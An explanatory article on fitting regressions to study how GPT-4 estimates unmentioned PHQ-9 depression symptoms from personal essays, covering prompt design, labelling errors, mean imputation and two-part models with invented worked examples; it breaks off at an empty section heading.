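# Using regression to study how language models estimate risk factors that a text does not mention

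## What the method measures and where it comes from

Regression on inferred scores is a method for studying how a language model estimates facts about a person that a text does not mention. The model reads a personal essay or a clinical note, scores the risk factors that the text mentions, and estimates scores for those the text omits. An analyst collects both sets of scores over many texts and fits an equation that predicts the second set from the first. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for symptoms of depression, using essays by 955 people and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The same analysis would suit cardiology notes that record smoking and age but omit blood pressure.

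A short invented essay shows the parts:

> I've felt low for most of the past two weeks. Most nights I lie awake until three or four, and the alarm goes at seven. My sister rings on Sundays and I tell her work is busy.

The writer mentions low mood and poor sleep. Appetite does not come up. A model that had to score all nine symptoms on a standard depression questionnaire might return something like this (the numbers are invented too):

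| Symptom | Score (0–3) | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 2 | stated |
| Sleep problems | 2 | stated |
| Loss of interest or pleasure | 1 | inferred |
| Fatigue | 2 | inferred |
| Appetite change | 1 | inferred |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 1 | inferred |
| Difficulty concentrating | 1 | inferred |
| Slowed or restless movement | 0 | inferred |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0 | inferred |

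The questionnaire is the PHQ-9, the depression part of the Patient Health Questionnaire. Patients normally fill it in themselves. They give each symptom a 0 if it has not troubled them in the past two weeks and a 3 if it has troubled them almost daily, with 1 and 2 in between, so the highest possible total is 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20. They also compared the totals of 580 patients with the results of interviews by mental health professionals. Among these patients, 88% of those with major depression scored 10 or more, and 88% of those without it scored below 10.

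In the invented case the two stated scores add up to 4, which is below even the mild range. The inferred scores add 6 more and carry the writer to 10. So most of the result, and the whole of the difference between "minimal" and "moderate", comes from symptoms the writer never brought up. This is not a contrived proportion: in the depression study about three-quarters of GPT-4's symptom scores were inferred. (Kroenke and colleagues validated the threshold on patients' own answers, not on totals that a model has mostly filled in.)

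A stated factor is one that the text names, and its stated score is the severity the model gives it. An inferred factor is one that the text does not name, and its inferred score is the model's estimate. Ganesan and colleagues call these factors "explicit" and "implicit". The model sorts the factors, so "stated" means stated in the model's reading of the text.

Why did the appetite score come out as 1? One essay cannot settle that, but several hundred can settle a narrower question. Among essays whose writers do not mention appetite, how does the inferred appetite score vary with the stated scores for mood, sleep and the other symptoms? The regression is an equation of this form:

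inferred appetite ≈ constant + b₁ × stated mood + b₂ × stated sleep + … (one term for each other symptom)

Each coefficient b is the expected change in the inferred score when one stated score rises by one unit and the other predictors stay the same. Suppose the fitted value of b₂, the coefficient for sleep, is 0.25. If two groups of essays match on every stated score except sleep, which is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, the equation predicts an average inferred appetite score half a point higher in the second group. Because the language model gives only whole-number scores, this difference might mean that about half the essays in the second group score one point higher.

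### Integration and surface correlation

A coefficient of 0.25 comes from comparing essays by different people, not from changing only the sentence about sleep in one person's essay. This makes the coefficient hard to interpret, because at least two quite different processes would produce the same number.

The first is integration, where the model's estimate of appetite depends on the sleep problem itself. Changing the middle sentence of the essay to "I sleep well", and nothing else, lowers the appetite score.

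The second is surface correlation. People who sleep badly may also write more bleakly, and a model that responds to bleak wording will then score both sleep and appetite higher, so the two scores move together. In that case, changing the sentence about sleep while keeping the essay just as bleak would leave the appetite score unchanged. Overall severity can have the same effect if the model raises every score when an essay suggests severe depression. Holding the stated mood score fixed in the regression removes part of this effect, but a four-level score is only a crude measure of how bleak an essay sounds.

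A published example from the depression study shows traces of both surface correlation and integration. The writer of the essay described feeling overwhelmed and resentful but did not mention sleep or loss of interest. GPT-4 had to give a reason for every estimate. For loss of interest, it cited "the overall tone of hopelessness and resentment", which plainly describes surface correlation. For sleep, it wrote that stress and emotional unpredictability may affect sleep patterns, which is closer to integration. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced its scores, but these make it hard to assume that only one process is at work.

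For a clinician, the difference matters when a patient describes symptoms in a flat tone. If such a patient reports sleeping four hours a night, a model that integrates the reported symptoms should still raise its estimate for fatigue or appetite problems. A model that follows tone will underestimate that patient's symptoms, and a coefficient fitted on a sample in which tone and symptoms mostly agree will not reveal the error.

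### The name

Ganesan and colleagues call their analysis "multivariate linear regression", but that term usually refers to a somewhat different technique. *"Multiple" and "Multivariate"* (Madadizadeh and Bahariniya, 2026), a letter about how often medical researchers confuse the two words, gives the usual definitions. Multiple regression has one outcome and several predictors, as when a researcher predicts serum cholesterol from age, body mass index and physical activity. Multivariate regression has several outcomes, as when a trial tests a drug's effect on systolic and diastolic blood pressure together.

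The depression study fits a separate equation for each symptom, using the scores of the other eight as predictors. By these definitions, that is multiple regression done nine times. A multivariate fit would be awkward here because it requires all the outcomes for each essay, and an essay that mentions sleep has no inferred sleep score. The label doesn't affect the coefficients and matters mainly to someone choosing a software routine or checking what a paper did.

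### Regressing a judge on the cues

Psychologists were fitting equations of this kind to human judges some seventy years ago. The idea goes back to Egon Brunswik, who was interested in how people judge things they cannot observe directly. For example, a doctor judges whether a patient is depressed from cues such as a slumped posture or a complaint about sleep, each of which goes with depression some of the time. In Brunswik's lens model, the cues sit like a lens between the environment and the person judging (Brunswik Society, 2025). One regression on the cues estimates how well each cue predicts the true state, and a second estimates how much weight the judge gives each cue. Comparing the two sets of weights shows where a judge relies on a poor cue or neglects a good one.

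The regression in the depression study fits the judge's side of the lens model: GPT-4 is the judge, the stated scores are the cues, and the inferred score is the judgment. Others have applied the lens model to language models more directly. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) expresses a decision as a constant plus a weighted sum of cues, and uses the weights to check whether a model and an organisation weigh the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree.

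Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, worked out what we can learn about a clinician from such an equation. Hoffman credited Brunswik and the psychologist Kenneth Hammond with the suggestion. He required that the judge receive only a fixed set of variables, the same ones for every patient, expressed as numbers or categories, so that any consistent difference between two judgments had to come from those variables. When judges also had interviews or general impressions to draw on, Hoffman thought the contribution of that material was "experimentally impossible to assess".

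The depression study does not meet these conditions. GPT-4 had access to the whole essay when it produced the inferred scores, so anything in the text could have influenced them, whether or not it fed into a stated score. A second departure seems to me at least as serious. Hoffman's judges worked from existing test profiles, but in the depression study GPT-4 produces the cues as well as the judgments. If it is severe with a certain kind of writer, that severity affects both the stated and the inferred scores.

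Even under good conditions, how well an equation fitted a judge's ratings was a poor guide to whether it matched the judge's own account of making them. Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine items of information about each person. A weighted sum predicted one judge's ratings about as well as that judge's consistency allowed, but left nearly 18% of the variance in the other's unexplained. Hoffman then asked both to divide 100 points among the nine items by how much each had mattered. The points agreed closely with the fitted weights for the less predictable judge, and less closely for the almost perfectly predictable one. In a related study, a psychologist described an elaborate procedure in which some test scores counted only in pairs and others only at the extremes. An equation built to follow that description correlated .88 with the psychologist's ratings,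 while a plain weighted sum correlated .91.

Hoffman's paper argues that an equation's accuracy does not show that the psychologist was simply adding things up, although he also remarked that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. Suppose the formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts a judge's ratings from two positive scores. The expression under the root equals (X + Y)², so the formula X + Y predicts the ratings equally well. The first formula involves squares, a product and a root, while the second involves a single addition, and no number of ratings could show which one the judge had followed. Hoffman wrote that even with perfect prediction, one cannot conclude that the mental process has been "discovered".

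The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so the same chemical formula describes both, but their crystals differ, and other tests are needed to tell them apart. Hoffman compared a regression equation to the chemical formula because it can be accurate without describing the underlying structure.

Individual weights can also mislead. In an example that Hoffman took from a statistics textbook, one cue correlates .40 with the judgments, a second does not correlate with them, and the two cues correlate .71 with each other. The regression would give the second cue a coefficient of −.57 even if the judge had never seen it, because including it improves the fit by cancelling irrelevant variation in the first.

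None of this troubled Hoffman much, because he wanted a model for prediction. Ganesan and colleagues also want to explain GPT-4's estimates. They use the regression "to uncover its mechanism behind symptom estimation", an inference that Hoffman's argument rules out. Their coefficients usefully describe how GPT-4's scores vary together, but identifying a mechanism requires a different kind of evidence.

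### Working from outputs alone

The depression study takes its general approach from a more recent paper, *Machine Behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which called for a broad research programme on how AI systems behave. Rahwan and Cebrian made the case to a general audience in the Nautilus article *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, comparing the field to the study of animal behaviour, which can make progress without physiology or biochemistry. They argued against relying on source code or internal architecture because neural networks' internal states are hard to interpret, companies keep their systems secret, and complex systems do things that their own programmers cannot predict. They also warned against treating machines too much like people or animals. That warning is relevant when a paper attributes a "schema of depression" to GPT-4.

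Secrecy is the most practical of these reasons. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that the companies behind many leading models do not release the weights or the training data, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour. A clinic that sends essays to a commercial model, for example, can still keep the texts and the scores and run a regression on them. The scores also go into the patient's file, so the clinic has reason to care about patterns in them, whatever their cause.

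The limits of studying only a model's outputs depend on how one studies them. Ku and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical realisation of those procedures. Behaviour can provide evidence about the first two. When researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in written text. The researchers could find this influence without examining the model's internals, but they had to vary the answer deliberately. The depression study used essays as people had written them, with sleep, mood and tone all varying together.

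Studying the third level requires access to the model's internals. Researchers cannot tell from outputs which internal states, if any, carry information about sleep into the appetite score. With a human judge, they have little alternative to inferring the use of cues from the judgments, but Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread* that they can examine a language model's use of cues directly if the developer has released the weights.

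## Collecting stated and inferred scores from the model

The essays in the depression study come from an earlier project by Gu, Kjell and colleagues. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025) compared several ways for people to describe their mental health, from picking words off a list to writing a paragraph. In August 2020 the team recruited adults in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website where people take part in research. About half the recruits reported a diagnosis of major depression or generalised anxiety, and the rest came from an unscreened group. After exclusions, 963 people remained, with an average age of 33, and 679 of them were in the UK. Seven of the 963 had no depression essay, which leaves 956, one more than the 955 that Ganesan and colleagues analysed.

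The essay question began, "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?" People were asked to write at least a paragraph, or to write about not being depressed if they had not been. The question named no other symptom. People wrote their essays before they filled in the PHQ-9, so the questionnaire could not have prompted them to mention sleep or appetite. A writer who left out appetite may have been eating normally, or may have had other things to write about.

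Two psychologists, both among the paper's authors, also scored a random sample of 209 essays. They first scored the symptoms for which they found "indicative" excerpts. They then estimated scores for the other symptoms from the essay and the scores they had already given.

### The prompt

GPT-4 received one essay at a time, with the same instructions each time. The instructions described the task of filling in the PHQ-9 to reflect the writer's state of mind, listed the nine symptoms with a short description of each, and then gave three steps to follow.

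In Step 1, GPT-4 had to record only the symptoms "clearly stated in the text", score each from 0 to 3, and quote the words that supported the score. "Clearly stated" is a stricter standard than the psychologists' "indicative", so GPT-4's labels would differ somewhat from theirs even if both read every essay the same way.

In Step 2, GPT-4 estimated a score for every remaining symptom. Ganesan and colleagues instructed it to give the score it would expect "while factoring the severity score of the symptoms already identified". This makes every coefficient harder to interpret, because the regression measures a link between stated and inferred scores that they had told GPT-4 to make.

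In Step 3, GPT-4 added up the nine scores and chose a category, from "None" to "Severe".

GPT-4 wrote all three steps in a single reply, using JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Each entry gave a reason and then a score. What a language model has already written can influence what it writes next. When GPT-4 scored appetite in Step 2, its reply already contained all the stated scores and any earlier inferred scores.

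Ganesan and colleagues used the 6 November 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. They also set a frequency penalty of 0.1, which reduces repetition by making a word or symbol slightly less likely each time the reply uses it. The penalty applies to digits too, so after four scores of 1, a fifth becomes slightly less likely regardless of the essay's content. The effect is probably tiny, and a new study can avoid it by setting the penalty to 0.

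Of the 956 outputs, 59 (about 6%) needed repair by hand. In some, GPT-4 reworded a symptom's name or narrowed it, for example to "Insomnia" where the list had "Insomnia or Hypersomnia". In others, it split the JSON into pieces, added a summary, or scored problems that are not in the PHQ-9, such as financial worries. Newer models make fewer such errors. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026), three models marked depression symptoms in Reddit posts, and only seven of 15,672 replies left out an item.

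### A labelling error

Cleaning up the format does not correct a symptom that GPT-4 put in the wrong step. The depression study's printed example, about the overwhelmed and resentful writer, contains such an error. The writer avoids talking to people "because my emotions are unpredictable". In Step 1, GPT-4 listed the words "my emotions are unpredictable" as a stated problem with concentration and gave it a score of 0. The phrase is not about concentration, and the writer does not deny having trouble concentrating, so the symptom belonged in Step 2.

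This error removes the essay from the set used to study inferred concentration scores. It also puts a stated concentration score of 0 into the regression equations for the six symptoms that GPT-4 did infer, as though the writer had reported concentrating well.

The depressed mood score in the same output is debatable too. GPT-4 gave it a 2 based on "I feel overwhelmed", which is not quite the same as feeling down or hopeless. The nine scores add up to 9, and GPT-4 labeled this total "Moderate", although the moderate range of the PHQ-9 starts at 10. The wrong label does not affect the regression, which does not use the category.

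### How often GPT-4 marked each symptom as stated

Ganesan and colleagues later ran the same essays through GPT-5, so the table shows how both models labelled them. The counts in the third column are calculated from GPT-4's percentages.

| Symptom | Stated, GPT-4 | Essays (of 955) | Stated, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 96% | 921 | 89% |
| Loss of interest or pleasure | 54% | 513 | 41% |
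| Fatigue | 25% | 240 | 17% |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 24% | 231 | 20% |
| Sleep problems | 11% | 108 | 12% |
| Difficulty concentrating | 9% | 90 | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 6% | 53 | 13% |
| Appetite change | 5% | 48 | 6% |
| Slowed or restless movement | 3% | 32 | 5% |
| Average | 26% | | 24% |

Depressed mood was stated most often because the essay question was about it. Someone who writes "no, I've been fine" addresses mood as directly as someone who writes "yes", so a symptom can count as stated even if the person does not have it. Because so few essays left it unstated, GPT-4 inferred depressed mood in only 34, and the study can use only those 34 to learn how GPT-4 makes that estimate.

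The averages for the two models are close, but some individual rates differ. GPT-5 marked suicidal thoughts as stated more than twice as often as GPT-4 did, and loss of interest considerably less often. Since both models labelled the same essays, these rates depend on the model as well as the text.

### Who decides that a factor is stated

In the depression study, the model that gives the scores also labels them as stated or inferred. This method takes the least work. Another argument for it is that a model that missed a remark about sleep had to estimate the sleep score, even if a human reader would label that score as stated. The drawback is that one misreading can make both the label and the score wrong.

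Requiring a quotation helps because a program can check whether the quoted words occur in the text. In Chen's study, the two larger models quoted posts word for word at least 97.7% of the time, and a small model did so 92.4% of the time on one set of posts and 80.9% on another. But this check catches only invented quotations, so "My emotions are unpredictable" would pass because it is in the essay.

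Human labellers can judge whether a quotation fits the symptom, but they are slower and also make mistakes. Chen mentions a collection of Reddit posts labelled for PHQ-9 symptoms, in which a mental health professional later found many false positives for loss of interest. The labels that matter most are often few enough to check by hand. GPT-4 marked appetite, movement and suicidal thoughts as stated only 133 times in total, so one person could check them all in a day. Finding the mentions that GPT-4 missed would take longer, because someone would have to read a sample of the other essays. For the depression study, the excerpts that the psychologists marked in 209 essays could be used to find missed mentions.

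A second model can check every label with little extra effort. In *HiMA-MDD* (2026), a system for clinical interviews, one model judges whether the evidence for a symptom is sufficient and cites the passages, and another sets the final score after a review. The paper includes a worked case. *EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check for signs of depression in video, such as long pauses or a lowered head. A model compares each proposed sign with the recording before the system uses it. The automatic annotations agreed with human labels 91% of the time, though spotting a pause is a different task from deciding whether a sentence is about concentration.

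Two models can miss the same errors, so people are still needed. A sensible approach is to have the second model check every label, and have people check the rare labels and a random sample of the rest.

### Denied symptoms

A writer who says "I sleep well" has mentioned sleep, so it is natural to record a stated score of 0. If the analyst treated the statement as an omission, the model would have to estimate something the writer had already answered. The stated sleep scores would also lose their lowest values, and the regression could no longer compare people who report bad sleep with people who report good sleep. The depression study's prompt implies the same approach, since Step 1 covers whatever the text clearly states and a closing line defines 0 as a symptom the person did not experience.

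A bare 0 can also come from a misfiled quotation. Chen's models had to mark each symptom as present, absent or unclear, which separates a denial from a lack of information. They chose "absent" in well under 1% of judgments. When Chen also asked one of them for a quotation to support each absence, the share rose only from 0.30% to 0.35%. Chen concludes that the posts, not the prompt, explain the low share, and people writing on Reddit do seldom list the symptoms they don't have. Denials should be more common in the depression study, at least for mood, because its question invited people who were not depressed to write about that.

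Requiring every stated 0 to come with a quotation in which the writer denies the symptom would catch many errors. The concentration score in the printed example does not meet this requirement.

Some passages mention a symptom without saying whether the writer has it now. "I slept badly all last year" and "my husband can't sleep" both bring up sleep, but the PHQ-9 asks about the writer's own last two weeks. Fu and colleagues have their text agents note whether each passage describes current experience, the past, a denial, another person or the topic in general. The analyst can use these labels to leave past experiences and mentions of other people out of the stated scores, then add them back to see whether the coefficients change.

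### One call or several

Collecting all the scores in one reply takes fewer model calls, and it suits a study of how stated scores feed into estimates because the model can see the stated scores when it makes the estimates. The usual objection is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences the rating of every item. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses separate judgments, with the model assessing one criterion per call.

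It remains unclear how strong the halo is in language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, found that the models compared badly with some human raters and well with others, depending on the set of essays. The measure was also unstable, as the same human raters had halo values of .00 to .26 under one statistical calibration and .36 to .59 under another.

Separate calls prevent scores the model has already written down from influencing later ones, but the model still reads the whole text each time, so the text's tone can affect every answer. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, scored 189 interviews with 11 models, using a separate prompt for each item of the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts). The eight scores still moved closely together, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a measure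 of consistency between items, with a maximum of 1) of 0.91. Across Lin's configurations, alpha had practically no relation to accuracy.

A study can also split the task into two stages. The model labels and scores the stated factors in one call, then estimates each missing factor in its own call. The analyst can run the second stage with and without the stated scores in the prompt to see how much the estimates depend on them.

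The order of the items matters most when the model scores them in a single reply. In the printed example, GPT-4 followed the questionnaire's order in Step 2, starting with loss of interest and ending with suicidal thoughts. If it always does so, an analyst cannot distinguish how it estimates suicidal thoughts from the effect of estimating them last. Shuffling the items for each essay and recording the order solves this. A fixed order is simpler and matches the questionnaire people fill in, and it does no harm if each item has its own call.

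Such details can matter. Lin first used answer letters in which A meant "not at all", then reversed them so that A meant "nearly every day". The reversal changed the share of people a model flagged as depressed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. The experiment varied the order of the answers, not the order of the items. It also supports the depression study's use of digits, which ranked people more accurately than letters did.

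### One answer or repeated samples

A single answer at temperature 0 gives the analyst one whole number per symptom but doesn't show how close the decision was. A model that gives the answer 1 a probability of 55% and the answer 2 a probability of 45% will return 1, just as it would if the probability of 1 were 99%. Averaging repeated answers at a higher temperature distinguishes these two cases. Lin avoided repeats by reading the probabilities directly and averaging the possible answers weighted by probability, which would give 1.45 in this example, but not every commercial provider makes those probabilities available.

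Chen notes that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, and that Claude Sonnet 5 accepts no temperature setting. Chen ran two hosted models twice on the same 706 posts. When the models marked symptoms and a fixed rule converted these into a severity label, 21 labels changed between runs for one model and 29 for the other. When the models reasoned freely and chose the label themselves, 105 and 132 changed. The depression study's format, with its fixed list of symptoms, is closer to the first method, which was more consistent.

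Repeating the whole three-step output may change a factor's label from stated in one run to inferred in the next, so it is better to settle the labels first and repeat only the scoring.

Repeating the same prompt shows only how much the model's answers vary by chance. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate sentences and judge whether answers were correct. Changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points, and switching models changed the judges' leniency by up to 56 percentage points. In Lin's interviews, the choice of model accounted for 30% of the variance in total scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5%. A researcher with a budget for ten runs would probably learn more by trying a few wordings and a second model than by repeating one prompt ten times.

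### Asking about every symptom alike

Other systems do not distinguish between stated and inferred factors. *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a prompt that lists the PHQ-8 items and tells the model to score each from 0 to 3 and add up the scores. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, Lee, Han and Woo (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer 23 questions about each interview on a scale from 0 to 10, with one question per call. Eight of the questions covered the PHQ-8 symptoms, and the others covered sentiment, style and habits of thought such as catastrophising. They then used regression to predict the interviewees' own PHQ-8 totals from the model's 23 scores. Their aim was to measure depression, whereas Ganesan and colleagues wanted to explain GPT-4's estimates.

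The uniform design gives every person a complete set of scores, so the regression has no missing values to fill in. The design also held up reasonably well when Lee and colleagues varied the procedure. On 46 test interviews, their near-deterministic setting missed the true total by 2.91 points on average. Ten runs with random sampling gave errors between 2.85 and 3.45, and a reworded prompt gave 3.22. One of the 23 questions failed. It asked how self-focused a person's language was, and the model gave a score of 8 for 137 of 140 interviews. A score that hardly varies is useless as a predictor, and checking each score's distribution before fitting would reveal this.

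A drawback of this design is that a low score is ambiguous. An appetite score of 1 might record a mild complaint, or it might be a guess about someone who never mentioned food. Lin's results suggest how much can depend on such guesses. One of Lin's five instructions was to rate only what the person explicitly reported and to treat undiscussed symptoms as absent. It lowered the median share of people flagged by 27 percentage points compared with the other four. The gap could well be wider for essays than for interviews, because an essay writer may never mention sleep, whereas an interviewer can ask about it.

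A new study can combine the advantages of both designs. The model scores all nine symptoms in separate calls with identical questions, and another pass labels each symptom as stated or not. The analyst can then split the scores into stated and inferred and fit the same regression, without having told the model to base its estimates on the symptoms it had already scored.

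## Fitting the regression

Ganesan and colleagues fit one equation for each of the nine symptoms:

inferred scoreᵢ = Σ βⱼ × stated scoreⱼ, summed over the eight symptoms j other than i

The equation predicts the inferred scores of symptom i, the target, and βⱼ is the coefficient of symptom j. Each of the nine targets has eight predictors, so there are 72 coefficients in total.

The data table for appetite has one row for each essay that does not state appetite, because only those essays have an inferred appetite score. The outcome column holds that score, and eight predictor columns hold the essay's stated scores for the other symptoms.

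Most cells in the predictor columns are empty, since few writers mention more than two or three symptoms. Ganesan and colleagues fill each empty cell with the mean score for that symptom. Dropping every incomplete row instead would leave at most 32 essays in the appetite equation, because only 32 mention slowed or restless movement. The researchers then fit the equation, repeat the fit on 500 bootstrap resamples, and omit from their figure every coefficient whose 90% interval includes zero.

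### A worked example

The ten invented essays below have two predictors instead of eight, so a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Brackets mark inferred scores.

| Essay | Mood | Sleep | Appetite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | (1) |
| B | 1 | 3 | (1) |
| C | 2 | 1 | (1) |
| D | 2 | 3 | (2) |
| E | 1 | (0) | (0) |
| F | 1 | (0) | (0) |
| G | 2 | (0) | (0) |
| H | 2 | (1) | (1) |
| I | 2 | (1) | 2 |
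| J | 1 | (0) | 0 |

The target is appetite, so we exclude essays I and J, which state it. Only stated scores serve as predictors, so we also remove the inferred sleep scores of E, F, G and H. We fill each of these four gaps with 2, the mean of the stated sleep scores (1, 3, 1 and 3).

Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the constant and coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Here it gives:

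inferred appetite ≈ −0.5 + 0.5 × mood + 0.25 × sleep

Mood and sleep are balanced in these essays, so simple averages give the same coefficients. The average inferred appetite score is 1.0 where mood is 2 and 0.5 where mood is 1, so the mood coefficient is 0.5. The average is 1.5 where the stated sleep score is 3 and 1.0 where it is 1. That is a difference of 0.5 over two units, so the sleep coefficient is 0.25. The four essays with filled-in sleep scores are exactly at the mean of the sleep column, so they don't affect this coefficient.

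The bootstrap shows how much these numbers depend on which essays are in the sample. Each resample draws eight essays from the original eight with replacement. Suppose one resample contains A twice, B not at all, and the others once. The stated sleep scores are then 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the fill value drops to 1.5. Refitting gives 0.30 for mood and 0.40 for sleep.

After 500 such refits, the analyst sorts the sleep coefficients and discards the 25 lowest and 25 highest. The remaining 450 span the 90% interval. Under the depression study's rule, the analyst would drop the coefficient if the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.52, which includes zero, and keep it if the interval ran from 0.06 to 0.47.

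Eight essays are too few for resampling to work well. About one resample in five has fewer than two different stated sleep scores, so the sleep column is constant and its coefficient can't be estimated. The same problem occurs in the real data wherever a symptom is rare.

### What mean filling does to a coefficient

The first version of the depression study describes the fill value as "the mean score for that symptom", and the revised version calls it the "dataset mean". Either phrase could mean the average of only the stated scores or of all 955 scores, including the inferred ones.

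In the worked example, the mean of all ten sleep scores is 1. Filling the gaps with 1 instead of 2 doubles the sleep coefficient, from 0.25 to 0.5, although no writer's sleep or appetite score has changed. The sleep column now has a 3 in two essays and a 1 in six, and four of those six never mention sleep. Those four also have low appetite scores, with an average of 0.25, compared with 1.25 for the essays that mention sleep. The coefficient therefore reflects partly the difference between bad sleep and mild sleep problems, and partly the difference between essays that mention sleep and essays that don't.

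The version with the mixed coefficient also fits better, accounting for 57% of the variance in the appetite scores, against 21% when the fill is 2. An analyst who chose the fill value by fit would therefore choose the wrong one for studying severity.

GPT-4's published score distributions give a rough idea of the possible fill values in the depression study. The means calculated from them, over all essays, are 0.76 for sleep, 0.46 for appetite and 0.17 for suicidal thoughts. People who bring up suicidal thoughts unprompted probably score well above 0.17 on average. If these means were the fill values, the coefficients for rarely mentioned symptoms may depend a good deal on whether an essay mentions the symptom.

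Filling gaps with the mean of the stated scores is safer. Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Missing Indicator Method* that, with a single predictor, this gives the same slope as fitting only the complete rows. With several predictors, the result needs further conditions, such as gaps that occur at random and are unrelated to the outcome. Essays are unlikely to meet that condition, because people mainly write about what bothers them.

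Even at its best, mean filling suits only small gaps, and in the depression study 89% of the sleep column is filled. *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*, a textbook section on Stef van Buuren's website, uses the method to fill the missing days in a series of ozone measurements, which lowers the standard deviation from 33 to 28.7 and the correlation with sunlight from 0.35 to 0.30. The section warns that ordinary standard errors come out too small, because the formulas treat the filled values as real data, and would reserve the method for cases where "a handful of values are missing".

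### Separating mention from severity

Giving each symptom two columns fixes this. Henry, Tran and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Two-Part Models for Father–Child Relationship Variables* using a child's warmth toward the father, which has no clear meaning for a child who never sees him. One column records contact as 1 or 0. The other holds the warmth score minus a chosen reference value and is set to 0 for children without contact.

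For the worked example, the first column is 1 if the essay states sleep and 0 if not. The second is the stated sleep score minus 2, or 0 where there is none. This is how the fits compare:

| Treatment of the four gaps | Constant | Mood | Sleep severity | Sleep mentioned | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled with 2 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | | 21% |
| Filled with 1 | −0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | 57% |
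| Two columns | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 79% |

The coefficient for severity is back at 0.25. The new coefficient of 1.00 means that, among essays with the same mood score, those stating a sleep score of 2 have inferred appetite scores one point higher than those that don't mention sleep. In these invented data, GPT-4 would be responding more to whether an essay mentions sleep than to how bad the sleep problem is.

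The mention coefficient depends on the reference value. Henry and colleagues found that children in contact with a father they felt very little warmth toward had depression scores 0.42 points higher than children without contact. When the researchers moved the reference value to the top of the warmth scale, children in contact had scores 0.14 points lower than children without contact. The warmth coefficient was −0.28 both times.

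For symptoms, 0 is a useful reference value because the mention coefficient then compares denying a symptom with not mentioning it. In the worked example, the equation gives an appetite estimate half a point higher for an essay that says "I sleep well" than for one that leaves sleep out. But none of the ten writers denies a sleep problem, so that figure is extrapolated from scores of 1 and 3.

Henry and colleagues warn that the method is appropriate only when a missing value has no meaning or a different meaning, not when the value exists but is unknown. *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions* similarly warns that indicators for missing data can badly bias coefficients even when few values are missing.

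An unstated sleep score could be considered either unknown or nonexistent. The writer did sleep somehow in the last two weeks, so the writer's actual score is unknown. But the score does not exist as an input to GPT-4's estimate, because the essay gave GPT-4 no sleep problem to score. The two-column version is defensible here because the regression is about GPT-4's estimates. It would not be defensible if the aim were to learn how poor sleep affects appetite in people.

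Adding an indicator for each predictor doubles the number of coefficients. Van Ness and colleagues found that this can cause overfitting when a data set has many predictors, meaning that the equation fits chance patterns in the sample and predicts new cases worse. They therefore keep only the indicators that a statistical test links to the outcome. Their goal is prediction, but an analyst who wants intervals should repeat that selection inside every bootstrap resample. Otherwise the intervals will not account for the indicators having been selected using the same data.

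### How many essays stand behind each equation

When writers mention a symptom often, few essays are left for fitting the equation that estimates it, but there is plenty of data for using it as a predictor in the other equations. The reverse is true of symptoms they rarely mention. The figures below are calculated from the published rates at which GPT-4 marked each symptom as stated.

| Symptom | Essays in its own equation | Share of its column filled when it is a predictor |
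|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 34 | 4% |
| Loss of interest or pleasure | 442 | 46% |
| Fatigue | 715 | 75% |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 724 | 76% |
| Sleep problems | 847 | 89% |
| Difficulty concentrating | 865 | 91% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 902 | 94% |
| Appetite change | 907 | 95% |
| Slowed or restless movement | 923 | 97% |

(The shares are for all 955 essays and will differ a little within each equation.)

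The mood equation has eight coefficients, or nine with a constant, to be estimated from 34 essays. If these essays mention other symptoms at the usual rates, about 18 mention loss of interest, four mention sleep, two mention appetite and one mentions movement. The coefficient for movement would then depend on a single essay. The two-column version would need 17 coefficients, which is far too many to estimate from 34 essays.

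The other equations have hundreds of rows, but their coefficients can still depend on little data. For the movement coefficient in the sleep equation, at most 32 of the 847 rows contain a stated movement score. The rest hold the fill value and provide no information about how severity matters.

A new study could ask a more general essay question, such as how the last two weeks have been, so that more essays would leave mood unstated. Using GPT-5's labels would also help, since by the same calculation the mood equation would then include 107 essays instead of 34.

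### Bootstrap intervals and chance findings

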